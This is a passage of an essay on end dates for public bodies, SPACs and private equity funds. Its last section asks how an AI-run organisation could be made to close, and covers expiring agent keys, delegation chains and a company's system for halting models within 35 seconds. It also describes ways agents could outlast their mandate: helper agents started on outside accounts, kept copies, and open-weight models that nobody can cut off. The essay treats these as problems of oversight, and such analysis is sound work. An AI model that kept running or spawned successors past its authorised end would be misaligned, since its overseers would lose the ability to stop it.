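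The Resolution Trust Corporation's founding act set an end date of 31 December 1996 and named a successor. Helfer (1995), who then chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), explained in *The Statutory Transition of the Remaining Operations of the Resolution Trust Corporation* that whatever remained would go to a fund run by the FDIC, which insures bank deposits. Congress therefore did not have to reassign the work at the last minute, as it had to with the airline passenger rules.

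The RTC also had a separate deadline for taking on newly failed thrifts. Congress extended it twice, from August 1992 to September 1993 and then to a date in 1995, which the Treasury secretary set as 30 June. The act that made the second extension, passed in December 1993, also brought the RTC's own closing date forward to the end of 1995.

Almost no one in Congress wanted to prolong the RTC, because that meant spending more public money on a bailout. Davison (2006), in *The Resolution Trust Corporation and Congress, 1989–1993*, writes that without new money the RTC would have largely stopped work before the end of March 1991. Congress then provided $25 billion that the RTC could commit only until 1 April 1992. The RTC returned the $18.3 billion it had not used, and for the next 20 months it had no money to cover the losses of failed thrifts. The 1993 act that restored the money also made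 the RTC's end date earlier.

Some private firms had a reason to want the Resolution Trust Corporation to last longer. It awarded about 160,000 contracts, with estimated fees of $5.3 billion. Firms that managed property for it earned a monthly fee on any they had not yet sold, which rewarded delay, although they also earned bonuses for selling quickly.

The table combines figures on thrifts and assets from the Resolution Trust Corporation's *Statistical Abstract* (1995) with staff numbers from Helfer and other official documents. A thrift counted as "resolved" once the RTC had closed or sold it and protected the depositors.

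| Year | Thrifts resolved | Assets held at end of year | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 37 | $113 billion | about 900, in the first months |
| 1990 | 315 | $147 billion | – |
| 1991 | 232 | $130 billion | – |
| 1992 | 69 | $105 billion | 8,500, the peak, early in the year |
| 1993 | 27 | $64 billion | about 6,000, in December |
| 1994 | 64 | $25 billion | – |
| 1995 | 3 | $8 billion | 5,200, in April |

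The RTC sold or collected assets with a book value (their value in the thrifts' accounts) of $458.5 billion, according to its 1996 joint final report with its supervisor, the Thrift Depositor Protection Oversight Board. The RTC recovered $397 billion, or 87% of book value. The best assets went first, and recoveries fell from 97% of book value in 1989 to 62% in 1995, when much of what remained was bad loans and land with hazardous waste.

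The RTC estimated the total loss at $87.9 billion, well below the $105 billion Congress had provided. The Congressional Research Service's *The Resolution Trust Corporation* notes that critics accused the agency of both dumping assets and taking too long to sell them.

### How the RTC shut down

In early 1992, nearly four years before the RTC closed, its head and the head of the FDIC agreed to make almost all new appointments temporary. By April 1995 about three-quarters of the RTC's staff were on time-limited contracts, so it could shrink mostly by letting those contracts expire. Permanent employees had a legal right to a job at the FDIC. According to the FDIC, its staff rose from 9,789 at the end of 1995 to 11,856 on 1 January 1996, an increase of 2,067, equal to about a quarter of the RTC's peak workforce.

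The 1993 act also required the two bodies to form a joint task force, which started work in February 1994, 22 months before the closing date. It compared their methods and recommended that the FDIC keep 50 of the 76 RTC practices it reviewed and 49 of the RTC's 63 computer systems. The RTC closed its Denver office in March 1995 and its Kansas City office on 30 June, the last day on which it could take over a thrift. During the year it closed out 5,995 contracts and amended 1,090 others so that the FDIC could take them over.

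In October the Oversight Board released a final $556 million to cover future losses, based on a forecast that planners labelled "very pessimistic". The aim was to avoid asking Congress every year for more money for a body that no longer existed.

The FDIC received about $7.7 billion in assets, less than 2% of everything the RTC had handled. These included 1,091 properties with environmental hazards, stakes in more than 700 subsidiaries and joint ventures, and unfinished lawsuits. The FDIC also became the legal successor on contracts for continuing work, as it had announced two days before the closure (FDIC, 1995). The RTC's affordable housing programme continued under its old rules, as the law required.

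Some of the bodies supporting the RTC had to last much longer. The government had raised $30 billion for the RTC through bonds that mature around 2030, and a separate corporation existed to pay the interest. The Oversight Board lost most of its duties when the RTC closed but had to remain to supervise this corporation, until Congress abolished it in 1998 and gave the job to the Treasury.

The end date also caused problems. The Oversight Board's staff found that the early closure had left more of the work to the FDIC than planned, and that a temporary body closing early could not complete the system of financial controls it needed. The RTC had operated without a proper contracting manual until 1991 and without a full-time chief financial officer for almost two years. When the GAO audited the final accounts, it found that the RTC could not be sure it had recovered all that contractors owed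 from those early years. A temporary body has little time to fix early mistakes, and its leaders may have left before the consequences appear.

The RTC closed mainly because its work was nearly done. By the end of 1994 it had sold most of its assets and resolved all but three of the thrifts it would ever handle. The end date prevented the last few billion dollars of assets from being used as a reason to keep a separate organisation with thousands of staff open year after year. The assets that were hard to sell took years to clear, but a permanent agency with similar work could sell them alongside its own.

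### DOGE and its three parts

Trump created DOGE on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and later DOGE's public face, had promised that its final step would be "to delete itself". The executive order, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (Federal Register, 2025), renamed the United States Digital Service, an Obama-era office that improved government technology, as the U.S. DOGE Service. Within that office it created a temporary organisation to carry out an 18-month programme ending on 4 July 2026, the country's 250th anniversary. It also required every agency to form a DOGE Team of at least four people.

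Under the DOGE order, only the temporary organisation had an end date, and the order stated that closing it would not end or weaken any other provision. One surviving clause told agencies to give the U.S. DOGE Service, which had no end date, "full and prompt access" to all their unclassified records and computer systems. DOGE's widest power therefore outlasted the temporary organisation, whereas the Civil Aeronautics Board lost its main powers before it closed.

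Trump set DOGE's end date and could have changed it, since federal law allows such temporary organisations to last up to three years. By the time the date came, there was little left to extend. Musk had left in May 2025 after clashing with government officials, and in November Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, told Reuters that DOGE "doesn't exist" and was no longer a centralised body. *DOGE isn't dead* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Kupor then clarified on social media that DOGE might not have central leadership but that its principles, including deregulation and reshaping the workforce, were "alive and well".

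DOGE formally ended on schedule. Fox Business' *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (2026) quotes DOGE's last post, in which it declared its "formal mission" over but said the effort against waste, fraud and abuse would continue. A few days earlier, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told Congress there were no plans for a closing report.

The White House says Trump had a mandate to eliminate waste and has made the government more efficient. DOGE said it saved $215 billion, but its published records do not fully support that figure. Some experts dispute it, arguing that the cuts cost the government more than they saved.

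Critics have attacked the damage DOGE did more than the way it closed. Elizabeth Linos, a Harvard professor of public management, told Bogardus and Waldman (2026), in *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th*, that DOGE had taught Americans not to trust the government with their data. Wayne Crews, of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argued that lasting reform means changing the laws and institutions that protect the administrative state, which a temporary initiative cannot do. The Fiscal Times' *DOGE Is Officially Done* (2026) reports that some agencies have begun to refill posts. The health department, which laid off about 10,000 people in 2025, aims to hire 12,000 in 2026.

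### Where DOGE's people went

Nearly two dozen people whom DOGE hired or vetted were still in government weeks after the end date, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026). One was chief data officer at the Pentagon. Jeremy Lewin, who had overseen much of the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development, was running foreign aid at the State Department.

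Others had joined the National Design Studio, a separate temporary organisation of about 100 people that redesigns government websites. Two people close to DOGE called it DOGE's spiritual successor, though its role is much narrower. In 2025, a tax agency employee told Rogelberg that ending DOGE while its staff moved into the agencies was like removing a book's dust jacket and claiming to have got rid of the book.

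It is hard to judge how much of DOGE's work continued through the members who stayed. DOGE never published a list of its members, so outsiders cannot say what share stayed, and much of the reporting relies on anonymous officials. Those who did stay may also no longer be doing DOGE's work. In a lawsuit over access to Social Security data, the administration reported that all DOGE members had left the Social Security Administration. The plaintiffs replied that two senior officials there had been part of the effort or had helped it.

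In April 2026 the White House asked Congress for $35 million for the U.S. DOGE Service. In June its acting head, Amy Gleason, said it was largely continuing the work of the old Digital Service, and in July Bogardus and Waldman found it still recruiting. If Gleason is right, the permanent part of DOGE has gone back to improving technology, as it did before 2025 under its old name.

### What made it possible to close them

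These three bodies are a biased sample because this section covers only bodies that closed. A feature they share could also be common among bodies that never closed. Still, comparing them with the bodies described earlier suggests which features mattered.

The Resolution Trust Corporation ran out of failed thrifts to deal with, and the Civil Aeronautics Board had lost its control over routes and fares before it closed. DOGE is a weaker example. Its programme had a set length but no task it could finish, since there is always more spending to cut, and it stopped after its leader left, well short of the $2 trillion in savings that Musk had once promised. Finishing a task doesn't guarantee that a body will close, since governments gave the body that ran the Marshall Plan a new purpose.

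The people who could have renewed these bodies wanted them to end. Carter's administration and a majority in Congress wanted airline regulation to stop, and later Congresses were tired of paying for failed thrifts. Trump had advertised the end of DOGE. But the Texas plumbing board survived its end date because the governor wanted to keep it. An end date makes it easier for a willing government to close a body, but in none of these cases did an end date close one that the government wanted to keep.

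Staff had other jobs to go to, which removed one of the usual reasons to fight for renewal. But the more of them move together, the more of the old body survives, as at the Texas lottery. The RTC transferred about 2,000 people to the FDIC, mainly to finish a shrinking stock of work, while the FDIC was cutting its own staff. DOGE's people moved into other parts of the government without any formal transfer of duties, so nobody can say exactly which parts of its work ended.

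Each of the three would be one entry on a list of abolished bodies, but some functions of each continued. Federal control of domestic fares and routes, which the Civil Aeronautics Board had exercised, ended completely, one of the clearest cases of a large government function stopping. The Board's responsibilities for subsidies, mergers and passenger rules went to other departments. The RTC's main work also ended, because it was complete, and only the remainder was transferred. DOGE's central organisation closed but the U.S. DOGE Service continued, and the order that closed the organisation was written to protect the Service.

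Only the RTC had a full plan for its liabilities. It left audited accounts, a named legal successor and money for expected losses, because the 1993 act and its supervisors required them. The DOGE order required none of these. In the Social Security case, the administration argued that the court should dismiss the claims because DOGE would not exist after 4 July. Judge Ellen Lipton Hollander refused on 26 June, comparing the temporary organisation to "a company that goes out of business", which cannot escape responsibility for its actions simply by closing.

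## Companies and investment funds with a fixed life

Most companies can exist indefinitely, but some investors want an end date before they invest. A special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, raises cash from the public to buy a private business within about two years, and must otherwise return the cash. A private equity fund, which buys companies to sell them at a profit, normally has ten years. SPACs that miss their date often close, while most private equity funds run past theirs. One difference is that SPAC shareholders can take their money out when the managers ask for more time, while investors in a private equity fund usually can't.

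### The trust account and the vote

A SPAC starts as an empty company. Its founders, called sponsors, sell shares to the public at $10 each, usually with a fraction of a warrant, which is a right to buy another share later at a fixed price. The money goes into a trust account. Cambridge University Law Society's *SPAC to Basics IV Sponsor Perspective* explains that it can leave the account only to buy the target business, put capital into it, repay shareholders who withdraw, or repay everyone if the SPAC closes. The sponsors have to pay for the search for a target themselves.

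*Clauses with Claws* (Leal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the incentives of sponsors of special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs). A SPAC typically has 18 to 24 months to merge with a business. If it fails, it returns the trust money to the public shareholders. The sponsors get nothing, because their pay is 20% of the shares, which carry no claim on the trust.

To continue past the deadline, the sponsors normally ask shareholders to amend the company's charter. Shareholders can then redeem their shares for their part of the trust, whichever way they vote, and they have the same choice when the sponsors propose a merger. Investors who bought in the original sale can also keep their warrants after redeeming. The warrants are worth something only if a merger goes through, so these investors have an incentive to vote yes even if they redeem their shares.

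Shareholder votes on SPAC mergers used to matter more. When the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) first admitted SPACs in 2008, a merger could not go ahead if more than 40% of the shares were redeemed. Hedge funds bought shares and threatened to block mergers unless the sponsors paid them off, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the exchanges drop the limit. Rodrigues and Stegemoller (2023), in *Redeeming SPACs*, found no case in their sample of shareholders voting a merger down. On average 89% of votes were in favour, yet shareholders redeemed 54% of the shares. They call this "empty voting" and object that the vote no longer protects shareholders who keep their shares. Governments can similarly vote to renew UNRWA, the relief agency for Palestine refugees, and then give it no money.

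### One SPAC in numbers

Suppose a SPAC sells 20 million shares and puts $200 million in trust. The sponsors hold another 5 million shares and have spent $6 million on bankers' fees and running costs. After two years they have found nothing to buy, and they ask shareholders for another year. The extension passes easily, but the holders of 15 million shares redeem. Ignoring interest, $150 million leaves the trust and $50 million remains.

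A year later the sponsors propose a merger. Holders of 4 million of the remaining 5 million public shares redeem, so only $10 million reaches the business. If the share price then falls to $4, the public shareholders who stayed have lost $6 million of their $10 million. The sponsors' shares are worth $20 million, giving them a profit of $14 million. If the SPAC had wound up at its first deadline, the public would have lost nothing and the sponsors would have lost their $6 million.

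SPAC sponsors usually had to add a lot of cash to the trust or give up some of their shares to get an extension, and many shareholders redeemed anyway, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Are SPAC Extension Terms Improving* (2023), a law firm's note. The firm saw signs that year that SPACs were starting to keep more of their money on easier terms, but it called this an impression, not a study.

### What became of the boom

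Ritter (2026), in *Special Purpose Acquisition Company (SPAC) IPOs*, counts 248 SPACs that listed in 2020, 613 in 2021, 86 in 2022 and 31 in 2023. The 2021 group raised $144.5 billion. By the end of 2024, 314 of the 613 (51%) had liquidated or decided to, 227 (37%) had merged and 72 (12%) were still looking for a business or trying to complete a deal, according to Marvin (2025), in *Full-Year 2024 SPAC Review*.

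The table shows how quickly SPACs ended. The 2022 figures and the number active at the start of 2023 come from ListingTrack, a newsletter, and the other figures come from Marvin and SPACInsider's *Full-Year 2023 SPAC Review*. The percentages leave out SPACs that listed during the year.

| Year | Active at start | Liquidated | Merged | Liquidated, as share of those active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 692 | 144 | 102 | 21% |
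| 2023 | 531 | 193 | 98 | 36% |
| 2024 | 267 | 58 | 73 | 22% |

These rates are far above the 3.8% a year that Lewis found for federal agencies, as expected for companies designed to last two years. A better comparison is how often a deadline led to closure. Kroll's *Special Purpose Acquisition Companies 2023 Year End Review and 2024 Outlook* counts 197 liquidations in 2023, about 44% of the SPACs whose deadline fell that year. In recent state sunset reviews, the share that led to closure was 21%, or 11% without Ohio.

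Not all of these closures were due to the deadline. Boardroom Alpha's *SPAC Market Review December 2022* reports that 75 SPACs liquidated that month, many of them early to avoid a new 1% tax due to start in January. In late December the Treasury issued guidance suggesting that the tax would not apply to them.

At the end of 2023, 234 of the 267 active SPACs had extended at least once. Ritter found that shareholders redeemed 11% of shares on average at mergers in early 2021 and 97% in late 2023. His figures don't include the money shareholders had already withdrawn at extension votes. Marvin's account suggests that they withdrew most of it then. The average SPAC of 2021 had raised more than $230 million, but after several extension votes, the older SPACs usually reached the merger vote with $10 million or less in trust.

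Counting survivors exaggerates how much survived, because an old SPAC can be listed as an active company after nearly all its money has gone. Lists of abolished bodies can understate survival. The Texas Lottery Commission is on one, although its staff and games carried on.

The exchanges' own limit had less effect than the redemptions. The NYSE and Nasdaq both allow a SPAC 36 months on the exchange, but SPACInsider described this as "not a hard and fast rule", because a SPAC close to completing a deal usually got a grace period. The longest any had taken was 43.6 months, and SPACInsider expected the remaining ones to get no longer. A year later, 74 of the 196 active SPACs were more than 36 months old, and two were more than 48 months old.

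In 2024 the NYSE asked to extend the limit from 36 to 42 months for SPACs that had signed a deal within three years. The SEC's *Notice of Designation of a Longer Period for Commission Action* (2024) gave the regulator more time to consider the request. NYSE American, the group's market for smaller companies, has instead become stricter. It suspends trading as soon as the 36 months are up, even if the company appeals, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE to Boot SPACs That Miss Business Deal Deadlines Instantly*. Losing its listing makes a SPAC's shares harder to sell but does not dissolve the company.

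Another 144 SPACs listed in 2025, and redemptions fell to 68% of shares by the end of that year. PitchBook's *SPACs at VC's Gate* (2026) notes that most of the new SPACs have not yet completed a deal.

### What sponsors do as the date approaches

A deadline that costs sponsors everything also gives them a reason to buy almost any business. Leal and colleagues followed 1,231 SPACs that listed between 2009 and 2024, of which 625 had merged. They estimated the chance that a SPAC still without a deal finds one at a given moment:

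h(d) = pγ(γd)^(p−1)

Here d is the share of its maximum time that the SPAC has used, γ sets the overall level, and p determines how the chance changes over time. If p were 1, the chance would stay the same. The estimate of p is 2.113, so the chance grows in proportion to d^1.113, and a SPAC at its deadline is about 2.2 times as likely to find a deal as it was halfway through its maximum time.

The results suggest that sponsors lower their standards near the end, though they may also work harder. Returns around the announcement were 4% to 8% lower for late mergers than for others. The gap closed where the original prospectus both committed sponsors to buy more shares at $10 on the day of the merger and limited the value of the warrants. No single clause made a statistically significant difference. Sponsors chose these terms, and those more confident in their judgement may have been readier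 to accept them, so the clauses may not fully explain why the gap closed.

The right to redeem protects the shareholders who use it, but it may make sponsors behave worse. *A Dynamic Delegated Investment Model of SPACs* (Luo and Sun, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show two opposite effects. Redemptions now make it less profitable for sponsors to propose a bad deal, but sponsors who expect heavy redemptions later have less to gain from waiting for a good one. Luo and Sun conclude that banning late redemptions can leave both sponsors and shareholders better off. Such a ban is hard to recommend to investors, however, because Ritter finds that companies that merged with SPACs in 2021 lost 64% of their value on average within a year.

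### Private equity funds

A private equity fund is usually a partnership between a management firm and investors such as pension funds, university endowments and insurers. The investors promise a sum at the start. The manager draws on it over about five years to buy companies, then spends the rest of the ten-year term selling them. Partnership agreements commonly allow two extensions of a year each. The manager can often take the first alone or with the approval of a committee of larger investors. A third or later extension usually needs a vote of investors who hold most of the money. Investors cannot withdraw at any of these points.

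Most funds need the extra time. It often takes 12 to 15 years to sell the last company, and some funds stay open longer. Refusing an extension doesn't bring the money back quickly, because the partnership then goes into winding up, in which the same manager normally sells whatever is left, with no fixed deadline. The manager could instead hand out shares in the unsold companies, but few investors want them.

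When a manager wants to extend a fund, investors mostly bargain over the fee. Managers typically charge about 2% a year of the money investors have promised at first, and later a percentage of what the fund paid for the companies it hasn't sold. If a fund reaches its tenth year still holding companies it bought for $200 million, a fee of 1.5% brings the manager $3 million for each extra year. Investors may get this fee reduced or cancelled in return for agreeing to the extension.

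Managers also take a share of the profits, usually 20%, which gives successful ones a reason to sell. The conflict is worst when a fund has done badly and its manager has no prospect of raising another, because the manager then expects no profit share and the fee is the only income left. Investors call these "zombie funds". Managers reply that buyers will offer less if they know a fund must sell by a certain date, so a strict deadline would cost investors more than the fees do. This is a fair argument for a company that will sell well in two years' time, but managers of hopeless funds can make it too.

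More recently, managers have moved companies into continuation funds. The manager sets up a new fund, which uses new investors' money to buy one or more companies from the old one. Investors in the old fund can take cash or transfer their stake. The old fund can then close, while the same manager keeps the companies with a new end date and new fees. For a public body, this would be called a closure with transfer. The Resolution Trust Corporation also passed on the assets it could not sell in time, but to a separate agency.

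Critics of continuation funds object that the manager acts for both the buyer and the seller. A low price helps the new fund, in which the manager will share future profits, at the expense of investors who are leaving. Defenders say the funds offer a choice of cash that the old fund never did, and that some companies are worth holding for more than ten years. Most investors take the cash. They may be glad to get out, but they often have only a few weeks to decide and may not be able to judge whether the company is worth keeping. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring an independent opinion on the price or value, but a federal appeals court struck it down in June 2024.

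An investor who wants to leave a fund early can sell their stake, usually at a discount and with the manager's consent. The sale leaves the fund's assets and the manager's fee unchanged, whereas a SPAC's trust shrinks when shareholders redeem their shares.

### Why SPACs close and funds carry on

Managers can usually get an extension in both cases, but only SPAC sponsors risk losing most of the money by asking. That probably explains part of the difference in how they end, but not all of it, because earlier SPACs also let shareholders redeem and seldom closed. *SPACs* (Ritter, 2021) covers 151 that listed between 2010 and 2018. By 2021, 125 had merged and 18 (12%) had liquidated, compared with 51% of the 2021 group. After 2021, hundreds of SPACs were looking for businesses at the same time, share prices had fallen, and higher interest rates made getting cash back more attractive. Because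 investors could redeem, closure depended on what they thought of the prospects, and in the 2010s they were often content to go on.

Sponsors with a reputation to protect also behaved differently. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2025) reports that private equity firms that had set up SPACs chose to unwind them rather than do deals they considered poor. Leal and colleagues think SPAC sponsors in general have less reputation at stake than private equity managers, who need the same investors to back their next fund.

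The type of assets matters at least as much. A SPAC holds cash, so closing even a large one mainly means sending the money back. Of the ten SPACs that raised $1 billion or more, five liquidated, four merged and one was still searching at the end of 2024. Intelligize's *The Great SPAC Liquidation* (2022) reports that the investor William Ackman's $4 billion SPAC returned its money in 2022. A private equity fund with $4 billion in unlisted companies would need years to do the same, even if its manager and all its investors wanted to close it.

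SPACs differ from private equity funds both in how easily their assets can be sold and in investors' right to withdraw, so comparing them can't show which difference matters more. Some British property funds help separate the two, because they owned offices and shops but let investors withdraw on any working day. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, so many investors asked for their money back that several of these funds suspended withdrawals within weeks, because they could not sell buildings fast enough to pay them.

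## Whether an end date could bind an AI-run organisation better

An AI-run organisation ought to be easier to close than a Texas licensing board. In such an organisation, AI agents make most of the day-to-day decisions under a mandate that people have set. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that uses tools such as email, a database or a payment card to carry out a task over many steps. Agents have no careers to protect, and a computer can cut off their access at a set minute. The organisation would also own little that takes years to sell, unlike the British property funds that stopped withdrawals in 2016.

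No AI-run organisation is known to have reached an end date written into a law or a charter, so the arguments for and against have to rest on small commercial experiments, AI companies' measurements of their own systems, and inference from bodies run by people.

### The AI-run organisations of 2026

In 2025 Andon Labs, a start-up that studies AI safety, put an AI agent in charge of a vending machine at the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic. Within about a year the experiment had grown into AI-run shops and cafés, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026).

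One of the cafés opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. PYMNTS, a news site about payments, reports that Andon Labs signed the lease and then handed the business to Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini model. Mona had a budget of $21,000 and instructions to make a profit. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it advertised for staff, arranged electricity and internet, and got permits for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu needed. By mid-May it had spent more than $16,000 and taken in $5,700.

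*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the model's running fees matched or exceeded the takings. Ten sales a day can hardly pay for staff and rent, so somebody has presumably put in more money. If so, the budget did not work as an end date, because the owner could raise it.

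An agent called Luna manages the staff at Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco. In August it recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written the shop's attendance policy and then forgotten it. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said that another agent, Mona, forgets old orders when they fall outside the limited amount of text its model can process at once. An agent could forget an end date in the same way if the date appeared only in its instructions, so the date has to be kept in systems that the agent does not control.

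Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, bought three small digital businesses and handed them to a network of agents called Steve-001. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that by 9 November one business had more than doubled its monthly revenue, another's revenue was slightly below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, describes HurumoAI, a company staffed almost entirely by agents that the journalist Evan Ratliff set up as an experiment.

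Andon Labs and Skyfall own the businesses their agents run, so either company could close one at any time. A public body is harder to close, because the people who rely on it, the people who pay for it and the people who can close it are often different.

### A company to clear a permit backlog

Suppose a county has 24,000 building permit applications waiting. Its staff decide 1,000 a month and 1,000 new ones arrive, so the backlog never shrinks. On 1 January 2027 the county sets up a Permit Clearance Company, whose AI agents check applications against the building code and decide the simple ones, while a county official signs off the difficult ones. The agents can deal with 1,000 a month, which would clear the backlog in 24 months. The county owns all the shares and appoints the board, and the charter ends the company on 31 December 2028.

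The table lists what has to end for the company to be gone, and what happens to each item if nobody does anything.

| What must end | Who controls it | Default on the end date |
|---|---|---|
| Keys to the county's permit records | The county's IT office | They stop working if the office gave them an expiry date, and otherwise carry on |
| Rented computers and access to the AI model | The cloud company and the model company | They run for as long as somebody pays |
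| Bank account | The bank and the company's directors | It stays open |
| Contracts with suppliers | The company and each supplier | Each runs to its own end date, and some renew automatically |
| The company as a legal entity | Its shareholder and board, and the courts | It depends on the law where the company is registered |
| Copies of the agents' software, instructions and records | Anyone who holds a copy | They remain |
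| Successor agents, including any that the company's agents have started | Whoever holds the account they run on | They keep running |

The date in the charter directly affects only the company as a legal entity. A bank has no duty to close a customer's account on that date, and a cloud company will leave a computer running as long as the bill is paid. To make the date bind, the county has to build it into each of these arrangements, preferably on the day it creates the company. It could issue keys that expire on 31 December 2028, pay for computing in advance, and allow no contract to run past that date. It could also hold the company's money in an account that can be used only for listed purposes, like the trust account of a SPAC.

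Copies and successor agents are harder to deal with because the county may not know they exist. A contractor might keep the agents' instructions and use them for another client, or one of the agents might have started a helper agent on a supplier's account. If the agents run on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, no model company can cut them off.

### Who can dissolve a company

Company law lets founders choose an end date but rarely stops them from changing their minds. In Delaware, where many American companies register, a corporation lasts indefinitely unless its charter names an end date, in which case it expires on that date without a vote. It then has three years to settle its debts, lawsuits and property, during which it may not carry on its ordinary business.

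However, the board and the holders of a majority of the shares can remove the end date before it arrives by amending the charter. They can also dissolve the company early or restore its charter within three years after it expires.

A company's end date is weaker in England than in France. Under the Insolvency Act 1986, when the period fixed in a company's articles runs out, the shareholders still have to pass a resolution to wind it up. If nobody calls the vote, the company carries on. In France, an end date works more like a sunset provision, because a company ends when its term does unless the shareholders extend it. The term can be no more than 99 years, and the company has to consult the shareholders at least a year before it ends. If the company misses the consultation but the shareholders meant to continue, a court can excuse the lapse for up to a year after the term ends.

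Some outsiders can also ask a court to end a company. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke a charter that a company has abused. In England, unpaid creditors can ask a court to wind up a company, and a government minister can do the same in the public interest. None of these routes exists to enforce an end date that the shareholders have lawfully moved.

AI agents cannot dissolve a company or vote to extend one. They are not legal persons, so they can't own shares, and every director of a Delaware corporation must be a human being. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a founder might get round this by putting software in charge of a limited liability company, a more flexible type of business, and then withdrawing, leaving it with no members. Other lawyers doubt that this would work. By default, a Delaware company of this type dissolves if it has no members, unless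 the last member's representative agrees within 90 days to continue it. If such a company did survive, an end date would matter more there than anywhere else, because no owner could decide to close it.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes tying agents to a legal entity called an "A-corp". The entity signs each action with a digital key, which investigators can trace through a chain of permissions to the entity and the person behind it, without having to settle whether the agent that acted on Monday was "the same" agent on Tuesday. If the permit company worked this way, the county could end the company's legal existence and its agents' authority together by cancelling the key at the top of the chain.

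A legislature can make a company's end date firmer by keeping for itself the power to change it. Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States, a mostly private company, for 20 years from 1816. In 1832 Congress passed a bill to renew the charter, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed it, and the charter expired in 1836. By then the bank had obtained a charter from Pennsylvania, under which it operated until it failed in 1841.

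In the invented case, the county is the only shareholder, so the county council can change the date in the charter if it wants to. If a state law set the date instead, the council would have to persuade the legislature to change it.

### Keys that stop working

A digital key can include its own end date. The county's server signs a short message that identifies an agent, lists the records it may open and gives the time the permission ends. The database checks the signature, the list and the clock whenever the agent asks for a record, and from 1 January 2029 it refuses the request. If the council deadlocks over renewal, the agents still lose access, just as Florida's trucking law lapsed when its two chambers could not agree.

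In the 2024 *Atlantic* article "We Need to Control AI Agents Now", the law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed limited lifetimes for agents. He worried that people would set agents running and forget about them. He wanted a standard way for agents to wind down after a certain number of actions, amount of time or potential impact, depending on their purpose. Agents meant to run indefinitely or to have large effects would face closer scrutiny. *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024) discusses ways to achieve this kind of control.

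A limit on actions would suit the permit company, because its task has a known size. Its keys could allow 24,000 decisions, so the company would end when it finished the work or reached its end date, whichever came first. Study commissions also tie their end to their task, by closing after they report.

Researchers have since worked out parts of the system that such limits need. A database can't refuse an expired agent unless it can identify the agent and whoever authorised it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls the basic step identity binding, which means confirming who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The link need not be public. *AI Identity* (2026) surveys the technical standards and finds that most of them treat an agent as running software instead of a user. Some newer credentials name both the agent and its owner, so each permission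 can be traced to a person.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) presents a model that identifies an agent by facts including its owner, a certificate of the authority it has received, and a "delegation window", the period for which the authority lasts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that are limited in scope and time and that an agent cannot pass to other agents. It also advises organisations to decide in advance what happens when an agent outlives the session in which a user authorised it, such as whether its credentials expire, transfer to someone else or need fresh approval.

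If every key in the permit company depends on one above it, and the database checks the whole chain, a helper agent's authority should be unable to outlast the company's. No published test has yet used this design to close an organisation.

The best measurement is of how quickly an AI can be stopped. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out how the company contains and monitors its strongest models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that can stop them, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. In September the company had needed about two and a half hours to stop one job, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

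The Control Room acts at the point where the models produce their output, so it works whether or not a researcher's own program includes a way to stop. Each job stops unless its permission to run is renewed every few seconds. The 35 seconds arise because the system briefly saves the answer to each permission check, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If the Control Room breaks down, the models stop as well.

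By comparison, agencies can keep using Section 702 of the American surveillance law for more than nine months after it expired, and a Texas agency has a year to wind up. But the 35 seconds start only once somebody has decided to stop the job. Public bodies mostly outlive their purpose because nobody makes that decision, and the Control Room does nothing to speed it up. The Control Room also covers only research work on one company's own systems, whereas the permit company might use models from several companies, and the county would control none of them.

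A sudden stop would leave some applicants with half-finished cases. The county could instead give the agents separate keys that expire on different dates, so that they stopped taking new cases some months before they stopped deciding old ones, much as the Civil Aeronautics Board lost its powers in stages.

### Cheaper to close and cheaper to reopen

Closing the permit company would avoid some of the usual obstacles, because AI agents need no severance pay or new jobs. The Resolution Trust Corporation, by contrast, had to move about 2,000 people to another agency. A few people would still have an interest in keeping the permit company open, such as the official who signs off difficult cases and the contractor who maintains the software, but they would be far fewer than the employees of an ordinary agency.

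Closing an AI-run body by mistake would also cost less, at least in theory, because it would be cheaper to reopen. Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians put off closing agencies partly because closure is costly and hard to reverse. Suppose the council sees a one-in-five chance that it will regret closing the permit company. If reopening meant hiring and training new staff for $2 million, that risk would add $400,000 to the expected cost of closing. If it meant restoring saved software and issuing new keys for $50,000, the risk would add only $10,000. The council could then more easily justify closing the company before it was sure, and see whether anyone needed it.

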